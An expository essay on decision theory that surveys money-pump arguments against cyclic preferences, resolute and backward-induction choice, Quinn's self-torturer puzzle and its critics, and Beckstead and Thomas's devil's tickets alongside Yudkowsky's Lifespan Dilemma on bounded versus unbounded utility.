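# Sequences of Favourable Trades That End in Loss: Money Pumps, Growing Payoffs and Bounded Utility

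## Money pumps, transitivity and bounded utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and how probable it thinks the possible results are. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than refusing them all. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited Norman Dalkey with it. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

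The original money pump exploits an agent with cyclic preferences. Later constructions seem to exploit agents whose preferences are transitive. Some of these end in a sure loss, some leave the agent with almost no chance of a prize, and some leave it with no best plan. The dispute is over whether to blame cyclic preferences, unbounded utility, the number of trades, or the agent's inability to commit to a plan.

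### Preferences, prospects and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. Agents often compare options whose outcomes are uncertain, so decision theorists speak of prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ticket with a one-in-two chance of $99 is a prospect, and so is $9 for certain.

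Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Cyclic preferences break this rule by ranking C above A. In the 1955 example, which Gustafsson retells, a job candidate compares three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank matters more to them than an extra $500. But they prefer C to A because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

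Cyclic preferences need not look unreasonable, and they arise easily when an agent weighs several criteria at once. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), describes an agent who ranks a hundred alternatives on a hundred criteria. Each alternative after the first beats the one before it on ninety-nine criteria, yet the first also beats the last on ninety-nine.

The standard theory of rational preference leaves no room for circles. It assigns each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, which measures how much the outcome is worth to the agent. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

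EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

An agent that maximises expected utility prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. It therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's expected utility would then have to be higher than itself.

Gustafsson derives the theory, for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, from four conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can rank any two prospects. Transitivity is the rule above. Independence requires, roughly, that a preference between two prospects stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them settles every comparison. He defends the first three conditions with money pumps, and continuity with an argument that he admits is only almost a money pump.

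### Utility with and without a ceiling

None of those four conditions determines whether utility has an upper limit. Utility is bounded if it always stays between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit. It is unbounded above if, for any level of utility, some outcome has a higher one. Two simple functions for a prize of x dollars show the difference.

| Prize | Unbounded: u = log₁₀(x + 1) | Bounded: u = x / (x + 1) |
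|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $99 | 2 | 0.99 |
| $999 | 3 | 0.999 |
| $999,999 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Both functions give each extra dollar less weight than the last, but only the logarithmic function is unbounded. Its utility exceeds any given number if the prize is large enough, while the other function's utility approaches 1 without reaching it. The unit and zero point of a utility scale are conventional, and changing them does not affect whether a function is bounded.

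The ceiling matters most for long shots. Suppose the agent can have $9 for certain or a 1 per cent chance of a larger prize. With logarithmic utility, the sure $9 is worth 1, so the agent prefers the long shot if its prize has a utility above 100. That takes an absurdly large but finite prize, about 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. With the bounded function, the sure $9 is worth 0.9 and a 1 per cent chance of any prize is worth less than 0.01, so the agent always prefers the $9.

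Both agents are safe from the classic money pump because each ranks its options by a number. The pump tests whether preferences are transitive, and it can be described without utilities.

### The standard pump and the foresight objection

A⁻ is A minus a small fee. The candidate prefers A to B, presumably by some margin, so there should be a fee small enough that A⁻ is still better than B. We will use $20. Gustafsson takes as a premise that such a fee exists, because otherwise the agent could avoid the money pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

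The candidate starts with contract A. A dean offers to swap it for C, and the candidate, who prefers C to A, agrees. The dean then offers B for C, and the candidate agrees again. Finally, the dean offers A back in exchange for B and $20, and the candidate, who prefers A⁻ to B, pays. After three trades, each for something the candidate preferred, the candidate has the original contract and $20 less. In the 1955 story, the dean collects a fee at every step and then starts the next round.

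Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that anyone who could foresee the whole sequence of offers would refuse to take part. This objection is serious because the argument requires an informed agent. As Rabinowicz points out, people often lose to better-informed opponents without being irrational. The loss therefore counts against the candidate's preferences only if the candidate knows at least as much as the dean, including every offer the dean will make.

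Backward induction applies this foresight by working out the last choice first. At the last offer, the candidate would hold B and would pay to get A⁻. At the offer before it, the candidate is therefore choosing between keeping C and ending up with A⁻. The candidate prefers C to A, and so presumably to A⁻, and would keep C. The opening offer is then a choice between A and C. The candidate takes C and stops, having paid nothing.

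So the forewarned candidate makes one trade, whereas the agent in Schick's informal version refuses at the outset. Refusing at the outset is right for a candidate who instead prefers A⁻ to C. That candidate foresees accepting both later trades, and so keeps A. Rabinowicz shows more generally that, if a refusal ends the series, an agent who reasons backwards never ends up with something it considers worse than what it had at the start.

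### Pumps that survive foresight

For some years many writers thought the matter was settled. But in 1997 Rabinowicz, who had himself argued that foresight stops the pump, found that a small change makes it work again. The changed version has three rounds, and if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round.

The candidate from the earlier example will accept any offer in the final round, because it is always for a preferred contract and nothing follows. Reasoning backwards from there, the candidate sees that accepting every offer leads to A⁻. After refusing the first offer, the candidate would swap A for C and then C for B in the two remaining rounds, and end with B. The candidate prefers A⁻ to B, so accepts all three offers and ends up with a loss relative to A.

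This pump's weakness is its reliance on backward induction, which requires the agent to predict that it will choose sensibly everywhere in the tree, even at points it could reach only by having already chosen badly. An agent that has just made a mistake might reasonably wonder whether it will make another. Gustafsson gives a set of predictions that uses this doubt to make refusing the opening offer rational. Suppose the candidate expects to end up with B if it refuses the offer, and with C if it accepts, because of a later mistake. Refusing is then rational and accepting is a mistake. The predicted later mistake would therefore come only after an earlier one, when the candidate is not required to trust itself to choose well.

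*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) closed the gap by reversing the order of the offers and letting an acceptance, instead of a refusal, end the sequence. In the paper's "Upfront Money Pump", the agent holds A until it accepts an offer.

1. The exploiter offers A⁻ for A. In other words, the agent may pay the fee, keep A and go home.
2. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers B for A.
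3. If the agent declines again, the exploiter offers C for A, and after that there are no more offers.

An agent that reasons backwards starts with the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. Declining the middle offer therefore means ending up with C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would take B. Declining the opening offer therefore means ending up with B. The agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays the fee. It has paid to keep A, which it already owned and could have kept without paying by declining all three offers.

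In the dean's office, the candidate pays $20 to end the conversation. The candidate knows that if it continued, they would accept an associate professorship to avoid accepting the assistant professorship a moment later.

With the new order, backward induction at every point recommends a move that ends the game, so the agent never has to trust itself after a blunder. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to decline the opening offer. The agent would then reach the middle offer still trusting itself to choose rationally. If declining there were rational too, the agent would expect to choose C at the end. But B is better than C, so declining the middle offer cannot be rational. The agent would therefore take B, and since A⁻ is better than B, declining the opening offer was not rational either. The proof requires only that an agent who has chosen rationally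 so far continues to do so and expects to.

The loss can be large. If the agent will always pay one extra cent to move up its circle of preferences, the exploiter can prepare a chain of offers that begins with A at a price of $1,000,000.02 and drops by a cent each time. The same reasoning requires the agent to accept the opening offer. The chain contains about a hundred million possible offers, but the agent makes exactly one trade, so the loss does not depend on a long run of actual trades.

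These pumps exploit circular preferences, but an agent can violate transitivity without having a circle. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If only taste matters, the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups yet prefers three lumps to one. Small charges turn these preferences into a circle. If the three-lump cup carries a small charge, the drinker still prefers it to one lump but now prefers two lumps to it. If the two-lump cup carries an even smaller charge, the drinker prefers one lump to that. This step assumes that any small cost breaks a tie, which Gustafsson concedes is itself a special case of transitivity. To avoid assuming what he wants to prove, he adds a second argument that uses gambles in which the three outcomes rotate across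 three chance events.

### Myopic, backward-looking-from-the-end and resolute agents

Everything so far has depended on how the agent handles a sequence of choices. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were its only one. An agent that uses backward induction (also called "sophisticated") predicts its own later choices and takes them as given. A resolute agent looks over the whole tree at the start, forms a plan that leads to an acceptable outcome, and keeps to it. These agents end up holding different things in the three pumps.

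| Way of choosing | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A⁻ | A⁻ | C |
| Backward induction | C | A⁻ | A⁻ |
| Resolute, with a plan to keep A | A | A | A |

The myopic agent escapes the upfront pump. It declines to give money away, declines B because it prefers A, and then takes C. The agent with foresight pays because it looks ahead. So no single pump here exploits every way of choosing, and none of them exploits the resolute agent.

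That is the resolute chooser's reply. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, held that a commitment made at the start can keep an agent from giving in to later temptations. A resolute agent facing the upfront pump decides to turn down every offer, sticks to that decision, and leaves with A and all its money.

Gustafsson replies by considering the last offer, when the resolute agent holds A and could trade it for C. If the agent still prefers C, all things considered, but keeps A, it acts against everything it cares about at that moment, because a full description of the outcomes already includes whatever matters to it. At the beginning, the plan made sense as a way of getting A instead of A⁻ or B, but at the last offer the only alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers.

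Perhaps making the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that by then it does favour A. This is how Rabinowicz reads McClennen. The agent then keeps its money by giving up its cyclic preferences. Gustafsson thinks this supports the money-pump argument, since preferences that an agent must abandon to avoid a loss still look irrational. Or perhaps the plan takes away the agent's power to deviate. In that case the agent has bound itself, which was not an option in the original decision tree.

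The version that is hardest to refute gives the agent a direct preference for sticking to its plans. Its options at the end are then "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and it prefers the first. Gustafsson objects that the reasons for the plan have lapsed by then, so caring about it for its own sake is like honouring a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this objection restricts what an agent may rationally want, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The argument here seems only to set one intuition against another, since someone who values steadfastness is not obviously confused. But once steadfastness is part of the outcomes, it is no longer clear that the person's preferences over them are cyclic, and removing the cycle is a strange way to defend cyclic preferences.

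These answers rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. A convinced follower of McClennen will reject this principle, and then the pump fails. Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He thinks agents can be resolute, more so over short periods than long ones, and he denies that this changes the decision problem, because keeping to a plan takes a new decision at every step. But he does not think rationality requires resoluteness, so an agent who knows that it will give in later makes no mistake by allowing for that now. A resolute agent must also choose an outcome to aim for, which can be hard when each of A, B and C is worse than one of the others. Some preference cycles may still leave an option worth choosing from the whole set, but when one does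 not, the agent has no plan to keep to.

### What the argument takes for granted

Even if the pump works and the agent with cyclic preferences pays, a further argument is needed to show that its preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's argument uses two principles. The first is that a rational agent does not knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free. The second is that rationality does not depend on luck, so preferences that would force the agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. Cyclic preferences are therefore irrational even if scheming deans are rare.

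One might object that paying the fee in the upfront pump is sensible, because the agent cannot make its later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible, but he criticises the agent's preferences, which are why it can get A⁻ but cannot get A for free.

Rabinowicz built the first money pump that works against an agent with foresight, but he doubts that it proves irrationality, because an attitude can be well grounded and still lead to losses. His example is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose whatever happens. A woman fears that brainwashing will make her too sceptical about a hypothesis H. Let E be the event that she comes to think H only 50 per cent likely. She now gives E a probability of 1/5, and she thinks that H would be 75 per cent likely even if E happened, because she trusts her present judgement over her later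 one.

A bookmaker sells her a bet on E that costs 1 and pays 5. He also sells her a bet on H that costs 15 and pays 20, with a refund if E does not happen. Both are fair by her own probabilities. If E happens, he buys back the bet on H for 10, which she then also considers fair. She gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second, for a net loss of 1. If E does not happen, she gets her refund on the second bet but still loses the 1 she paid for the first. This sure loss occurs even though her distrust of her future self was reasonable, and a persistent bookmaker who adds a tiny bonus to each bet can bring it about even if she foresees it.

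Rabinowicz himself notes that the parallel is imperfect, because the agent with cyclic preferences keeps the same preferences throughout and expects no such decline. He offers a second comparison, with a married couple who share their property but decide separately. Of three goods x, y and z, the wife likes y best and z least, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader lets her swap x for y, then him swap y for z, then her swap z for x, charging for each swap. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has acted irrationally, but together they have lost money. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent spread out over time may be in the same position as the couple.

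The couple disagree with each other, though, while the job candidate's preferences stay the same throughout. This makes it harder to blame the candidate's loss on poor coordination alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's joint paper leaves open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. Another worry is that money-pump arguments prove too much, since infinite series of offers also cause trouble for agents with impeccable preferences.

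### Dougherty's deluxe pump

If the weak point is the agent's trust in its own future choices, one can try to build a pump that doesn't need that trust. Dougherty does this in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) by having the agent start with one of each good. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. A vendor will offer her three trades, regardless of which she accepts: a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. If she accepts all three, she has the same three pints as before and less money.

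The argument uses dominance rather than backward induction. One option dominates another if it does better whatever else happens. Suppose Jones is going to accept the two later trades. If she also accepts the opening trade, she ends up with one pint of each flavour, minus the money. If she declines it, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry. So she is choosing between a pint of strawberry and a pint of vanilla plus a little money, and she prefers the strawberry. If she is going to refuse the two later trades, she ends up with different holdings, but accepting the opening trade still makes the same difference to them. This is true for every combination of later answers, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other trades. Jones therefore accepts every trade, even if she has no idea whether she will be rational later.

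Dougherty acknowledges that the pump works only if the goods come in separate units and Jones's ranking of the flavours does not depend on how many pints she already has. It therefore does not work on an agent whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive once there are two or more in the freezer. It also does not work on preferences over things that cannot be held at the same time, such as the candidate's three contracts.

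The choices must also not influence one another. If accepting the first trade caused Jones to accept the rest, and declining it caused her to decline the rest, she would be comparing three pints without the money to three pints with the money, and she would decline. Dougherty thinks it is enough that her choices don't affect her later preferences and that she always chooses on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a bad choice now could damage her rationality later, and an irrational Jones might turn down trades just because she prefers them. Doubts about her future rationality therefore return, and the upfront pump, which also applies to indivisible goods, looks like the stronger of the two.

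The deluxe pump shows how much depends on Jones considering the trades separately. If the vendor offered all three as a single package, she would see that she was being charged to swap three pints for three pints, and she would refuse.

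## The self-torturer: a thousand small steps for money

The dean and the ice-cream vendor both profit from the trades they propose, but an agent can also follow a cycle of preferences when nobody stands to gain. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a man who accepts a long series of payments and ends up wishing he could give them all back. His preferences are hard to dismiss because, unlike the job candidate's, they seem to be ones almost anybody would have.

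The man wears a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. In the 1994 reprint of the paper, its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and the steps are so small that he cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, and the dial then returns to where it was. He can then stay there or advance by one setting, and he gets $10,000 if he advances. He may advance only once a week and, outside the trial periods, may never turn the dial back.

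Every week the self-torturer seems to have the same good reason to advance, since he will feel no worse and have $10,000 more. But settings far apart feel different, and the high ones are agonising. If he advances every week, he reaches setting 1000 after about nineteen years with $10,000,000. White (2017) writes that by then he would return all of it to have the device turned off.

### Where the circle lies

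Let S₀ be the device switched off with no payment, S₁ be setting 1 with $10,000, and so on up to S₁₀₀₀, setting 1000 with $10,000,000. The self-torturer prefers each of these states to the one before it. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer S₁₀₀₀ to S₀, but he prefers S₀ to S₁₀₀₀.

The self-torturer has no trouble ranking amounts of money or levels of pain by themselves. His preferences form a circle only when he ranks packages of the two. Suppose he can compare every package with S₀. He likes S₁ better than S₀ and S₁₀₀₀ less, so somewhere along the dial there must be a package Sₖ that he likes at least as much as S₀, followed by a package Sₖ₊₁ that he likes less than S₀. Yet he prefers Sₖ₊₁ to Sₖ, so these three packages are enough to form a circle, which the other 998 make harder to see.

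The standard money pump needs an exploiter who arranges the offers and collects a fee. Here the people making the offers pay the self-torturer ten million dollars and take nothing from him. His loss is his pain, which benefits no one. Quinn thought that most of us are like the self-torturer in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance. We can overeat one helping at a time without anyone arranging it.

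The self-torturer also knows about every offer from the start. This knowledge would protect him, as it protects the job candidate in the standard pump, if a single refusal ended the series. But Quinn's offer comes back every week, so to stop at a setting he has to keep turning down an offer he would prefer to accept.

### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, much as a resolute chooser would. The self-torturer might use the free trials to settle on setting 25, with mild discomfort and $250,000, and then stop there. Quinn accepted that the man's preferences are cyclic. He concluded that a full theory of rational choice has "a quasi-deontological aspect", meaning that a plan can bind an agent somewhat as a moral rule does, even when breaking it would get him something he prefers.

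But when he reaches 25, setting 26 feels the same and pays $10,000 more. On the usual view of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well an agent's choices serve his own ends, he should not pass up an option he prefers, all things considered. That rules out stopping at 25 or at any other setting below 1000. The view permits going to 1000, but that is worse than never starting. So whichever plan he chooses, he prefers another that he could have chosen. He therefore cannot use his pairwise preferences to work out which stopping point is reasonable, and Quinn needs some other standard.

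Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on intention and planning, tried to explain why the self-torturer should keep to his plan. He thinks an agent should stick to a plan if he can expect to regret abandoning it and not to regret keeping it. Bratman argues that if the self-torturer goes on at setting 25, he will probably continue all the way to 1000, because if he breaks this resolution he has little reason to keep a later one.

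In 2012 Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, replied that a rational agent has no reason to expect what Bratman forecasts. Setting 1000 is plainly unacceptable, so he can expect to stop before it. If he stops at 26, he has more money than he planned and no noticeable extra pain, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. The forecast may well be true of people who can't stop once they have broken a resolution, and they should keep theirs, but Quinn's self-torturer has all the willpower he needs.

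### Can every step feel the same?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, instead question the description of the case, denying that all neighbouring settings can feel the same. Suppose that during the trials the self-torturer visits each setting many times, in varying order, and describes what he feels as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Afterwards he gets a record of how often he used each description at each setting. If every setting had the same record as the next one, the records for 0 and 1000 would be identical. But those two records will be very different, so at least one pair of neighbouring settings must have different records.

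In Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, the self-torturer calls one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time. For the next setting, the figures are 96 and 4. Arntzenius and McCarthy think he should treat even this small difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. He then has to ask whether $10,000 is worth the expected extra pain, and at some point it no longer will be.

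Voorhoeve and Binmore defended the same conclusion in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), using the example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. However slowly the voltage rises, the reading jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. So even a crude instrument must respond to some very small step, and so must a person with a limited ability to detect differences.

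They allow that two neighbouring settings might feel the same to the self-torturer when he compares only those two. He might report "great pain" 51 per cent of the time at setting 750 and 49 per cent at setting 751 when he comes to each from setting 0, but 50 per cent at both when he switches between them. What he feels may depend on what he felt just before, and his memory may blur the two experiences.

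Quinn anticipated a version of this objection. Two settings that seem identical side by side may still differ in how they compare with a third, and he wanted steps too small to detect even in this indirect way. Tenenbaum and Raffman, who otherwise side with him, show that the steps can't all be that small. Setting 0 feels the same as setting 1. If no third setting can reveal a difference between neighbours, then 0 must also feel the same as 2, then the same as 3, and so on up to 1000. But in the story, 0 and 1000 feel different.

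This seems to refute the claim that no step ever makes a difference, but it shows only that some steps increase the pain, not that any step increases it enough to outweigh $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman also doubt that the records measure what the self-torturer cares about. He may care only about how he feels now, and he may feel no difference between two settings today even if he would describe them differently on other occasions. They think the puzzle remains even if every step is perceptible, because it still seems reasonable to accept a large sum for a slight increase in pain and to refuse any sum for a life of agony.

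### Ignoring small differences

Voorhoeve and Binmore's answer to this version, which they credit to Erik Carlson, is that the self-torturer is using a common shortcut. When two options differ in several respects, people often ignore any respect in which the options are similar and decide on the rest. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed that this can produce cyclic preferences. In an example adapted from his work, an employer compares three applicants:

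| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer treats a one-point difference as no difference and, when two applicants are not similar in either intelligence or experience, chooses the more intelligent one. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer chooses X, who has more experience. The employer chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by two points in intelligence, so the employer chooses Z, who is more intelligent.

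The self-torturer treats pain and money in the same way. Neighbouring settings cause similar pain but pay different amounts, so he decides by the money. He ignores the extra pain at each of the thousand steps and considers it only when he compares the last setting with the first.

Voorhoeve and Binmore don't call the shortcut irrational in general, because it saves effort and does no harm in most situations. But they think the self-torturer should drop it here and value each setting against a fixed baseline. At setting 0, he asks how much money would make staying there as good as moving to setting 11 with its $110,000. Suppose the answer is $60,000. He then considers setting 749 with its $7,490,000, and finds he would pay up to $50,000 to avoid it. Setting 11 is therefore better than setting 749. This method gives every setting a number, so the resulting order must be transitive. He can check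 the order by repeating the exercise from another baseline, such as setting 1000, and by comparing distant settings directly.

Some experimental evidence supports this diagnosis. Tversky got people to make circular choices, and when he told them so, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer keeps his judgements even when he learns where they lead. They also ask what those judgements are supposed to be mistaken about. A shortcut can give the wrong answer to a sum because the sum has a right answer, but the self-torturer's preferences are supposed to settle how much pain is worth how much money. The baseline method would certainly give him transitive preferences, but it is harder to establish whether they would be closer to what he really wants.

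### A transitive agent at the dial

It helps to see what an agent with transitive preferences would do with the same device. Suppose that the money from n steps is worth √n to him and that the pain at setting n costs n²/10,000. His total utility is

U(n) = √n − n²/10,000

Each payment is worth a little less than the one before, and each step hurts a little more.

| Setting | Worth of the money | Cost of the pain | Total |
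|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 184 | 13.56 | 3.39 | 10.18 |
| 464 | 21.54 | 21.53 | 0.01 |
| 465 | 21.56 | 21.62 | −0.06 |
| 1000 | 31.62 | 100.00 | −68.38 |

The step from 183 to 184 adds 0.0369 in utility from the money and subtracts 0.0367 for the pain, so he takes it. The step from 184 to 185 would add 0.0368 and subtract 0.0369, so he stops, with $1,840,000. He needs no plan beyond looking one step ahead, because every step up to 184 is a gain and every later one is a loss.

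Like the self-torturer, this agent gladly takes the early payments and would give back all the money to escape from setting 1000. He differs only in refusing some of the steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that nothing guarantees that an agent will reach a step he would refuse before he reaches a setting where he would return all the money. But an agent with a utility function must reach such a step first, because his total starts at zero and cannot fall below zero unless at least one step lowers it. Here the first losing step is the step to setting 185, long before setting 465, where he would rather have stayed at 0. The self-torturer can escape this result only by denying that the values of the steps add up.

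The numbers may also explain why every step looks harmless. If the agent goes one setting too far, he loses about 0.0001 out of a total of 10.18, and every setting from 160 to 210 is within 1 per cent of the best. A single extra step in that range is therefore never a serious mistake, but a step past the best setting is still a small one.

### Vague goals

Tenenbaum and Raffman think this agent still gets something wrong. Suppose he never wore the device but already has $1,840,000 and a back that hurts as much as setting 184. Someone offers him $10,000 for a single injection that will make the pain one step worse, with no further offers to follow. He refuses because the extra pain outweighs the money for him, as it did at the step to 185. They doubt that a person with ordinary preferences would refuse. In their view, such a person may, and perhaps must, take the money when the offer stands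 alone, but must stop somewhere when it is part of a long series. A standard utility maximiser has to treat the two cases alike, because the choice is between the same two outcomes in both.

Their alternative starts from vague goals, such as writing a book, which have no definite point at which the agent achieves them. On a Sunday afternoon, the writer could always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, so no single hour of writing is necessary. But if the writer chose the newspaper every time, the book would never get written. By contrast, a shopper who needs to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops must stop at the last one.

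On their account, a vague goal creates a requirement that covers the whole period and permissions that apply at particular moments. The author must write often enough to finish an acceptable book, and at any given moment may work on it even though another article would be more attractive and would do no harm. A person can therefore act irrationally over a year without doing anything irrational on any one day.

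The self-torturer has two goals, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. He fails at the first if he never starts and at the second if he reaches setting 1000. He is rational if he stops at any setting that achieves both acceptably. Because he has the goal of avoiding pain, he can rationally turn down a payment he would prefer to accept if he considered it alone. Stopping rationally does not require a plan or a best setting.

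This account explains why the series differs from the single injection, which does not put a life relatively free of pain at risk. It also leaves the cyclic preferences in place, although Tenenbaum and Raffman take no position on whether rationality requires transitivity. But the theory gives less guidance. If no setting satisfies both of the self-torturer's goals, he must revise one of them, and he may not be able to determine which by instrumental reasoning.

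Chrisoula Andreou, who has also proposed a planning solution, takes a related approach in her later work. She distinguishes an agent's preferences between options from the categories the agent puts them in, such as good or terrible. On her view, an agent can go wrong by ending up with a terrible option when a good one was available, even if every choice along the way followed the agent's preferences.

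### The puzzle as a heap

Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) argues that none of this requires a new theory of rationality. The sorites, or paradox of the heap, starts from the principle that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. Applied enough times, the principle implies that five grains make a heap. Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, but most agree that the principle is false. One grain does make the difference, though we may be unable to know which one, or there may be no fact about which one.

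Elson's first example is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a trail. One stone never seems to matter, so he never seems to have a reason to start. In Elson's precise version, the cairn needs fifteen stones and is worth 200 units of utility. Moving each stone takes half an hour, during which he misses television worth 4 units, and nightfall is ten hours away. Utility maximisation easily gives the answer that he should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, for a gain of 140 units. If the number of stones needed is vague, so is the right time to start, but it is still false that waiting is always better.

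Tenenbaum and Raffman denied that the self-torturer's problem is a heap of this kind, because he is comparing a little more pain with a little more money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that the heap can consist of those comparisons. The early steps are clearly worth taking and the late ones clearly aren't. In between, it is vague whether the next step is worth it, because the agent's preferences are not perfectly sharp. Elson's precise model has the same shape as the one above, with its peak at setting 10, and vagueness widens the peak into a range of settings. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in that range, since stopping outside it is definitely not the best he could do.

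Elson's practical advice is now almost the same as Tenenbaum and Raffman's. Both sides tell the self-torturer to stop in a middle region without a sharp best point, but they disagree about whether stopping means giving up something he prefers. Elson's model shows that a transitive agent could face this puzzle and find it puzzling. It doesn't show that the self-torturer is such an agent, because it assumes that the utility of a setting is the value of the money minus the disutility of the pain. Elson also admits that steps nobody could feel would be a problem for every view, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

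Tenenbaum and Raffman have another example, in which vagueness plays no part. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. It seems sensible to enjoy a few cigarettes and then quit, but the trade-off never changes. If the pleasure of a cigarette is worth 1, the harm of cancer is 200,000 and the chance is one in 100,000, then every cigarette has an expected harm of 2 and the smoker should never start. If the harm of cancer is 50,000, the expected harm is 0.5 and the smoker should never stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a theory that allows only these two policies needs a justification. One can reply that the pleasure of smoking probably does change, which would bring back a stopping point in the middle. With constant pleasure, though, a transitive agent who faces a small probability of harm at each step, instead of a growing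 pain, may have no reason to stop partway.

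## The devil's tickets and the Lifespan Dilemma

The smoker faces the same trade-off with every cigarette, but a series of trades is harder to leave if the prize grows at each step while the added risk stays small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe such a series in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A person is about to die, and there is no afterlife. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works with a probability of 0.999. If a ticket fails, its holder dies that night. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, the person has made 50,000 trades.

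| Trades made | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.4999 | 5.0 × 10⁶⁹² |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0067 | 6.7 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

The last ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night. Yet each trade offered ten times as much life and cut the chance of getting it by 0.1 per cent, and refusing such a trade seems overcautious.

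Suppose that utility is linear in years, so that every extra year is worth the same, and that dying that night is worth 0. Ticket n is then worth 10ⁿ × 0.999ⁿ, or 9.99ⁿ. Each trade multiplies the agent's expected utility by 9.99, so an agent that maximises expected utility makes all 50,000 trades and would accept another on the same terms.

An agent that gives later years less weight may stop sooner. If x years are worth log₁₀(x + 1), ticket n is worth about n × 0.999ⁿ, which stops growing after about 999 trades, so the agent stops there with a 37 per cent chance of 10⁹⁹⁹ years. But this utility function is also unbounded, so the devil can keep the agent trading by raising the prizes faster. If each prize, in years, has ten times as many zeros as the last, its logarithm grows tenfold at every trade, and the agent again accepts every trade.

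### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) had already used prizes that grow much faster than this. The agent starts with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within an hour. For one penny, a powerful being called Omega offers to replace this with a 79.99992 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The chance falls by one part in a million, while the new lifespan is 10 raised to the power of the old one, so even the logarithm of the lifespan rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). Omega then offers more swaps of the same kind for free.

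After about 2.3 billion swaps, the chance of survival has fallen to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the prize is a tower of exponents about 2.3 billion tens high. Omega then offers the original 80 per cent chance back for another penny. The horrified agent pays and ends up with the prospect it started with and two pennies less.

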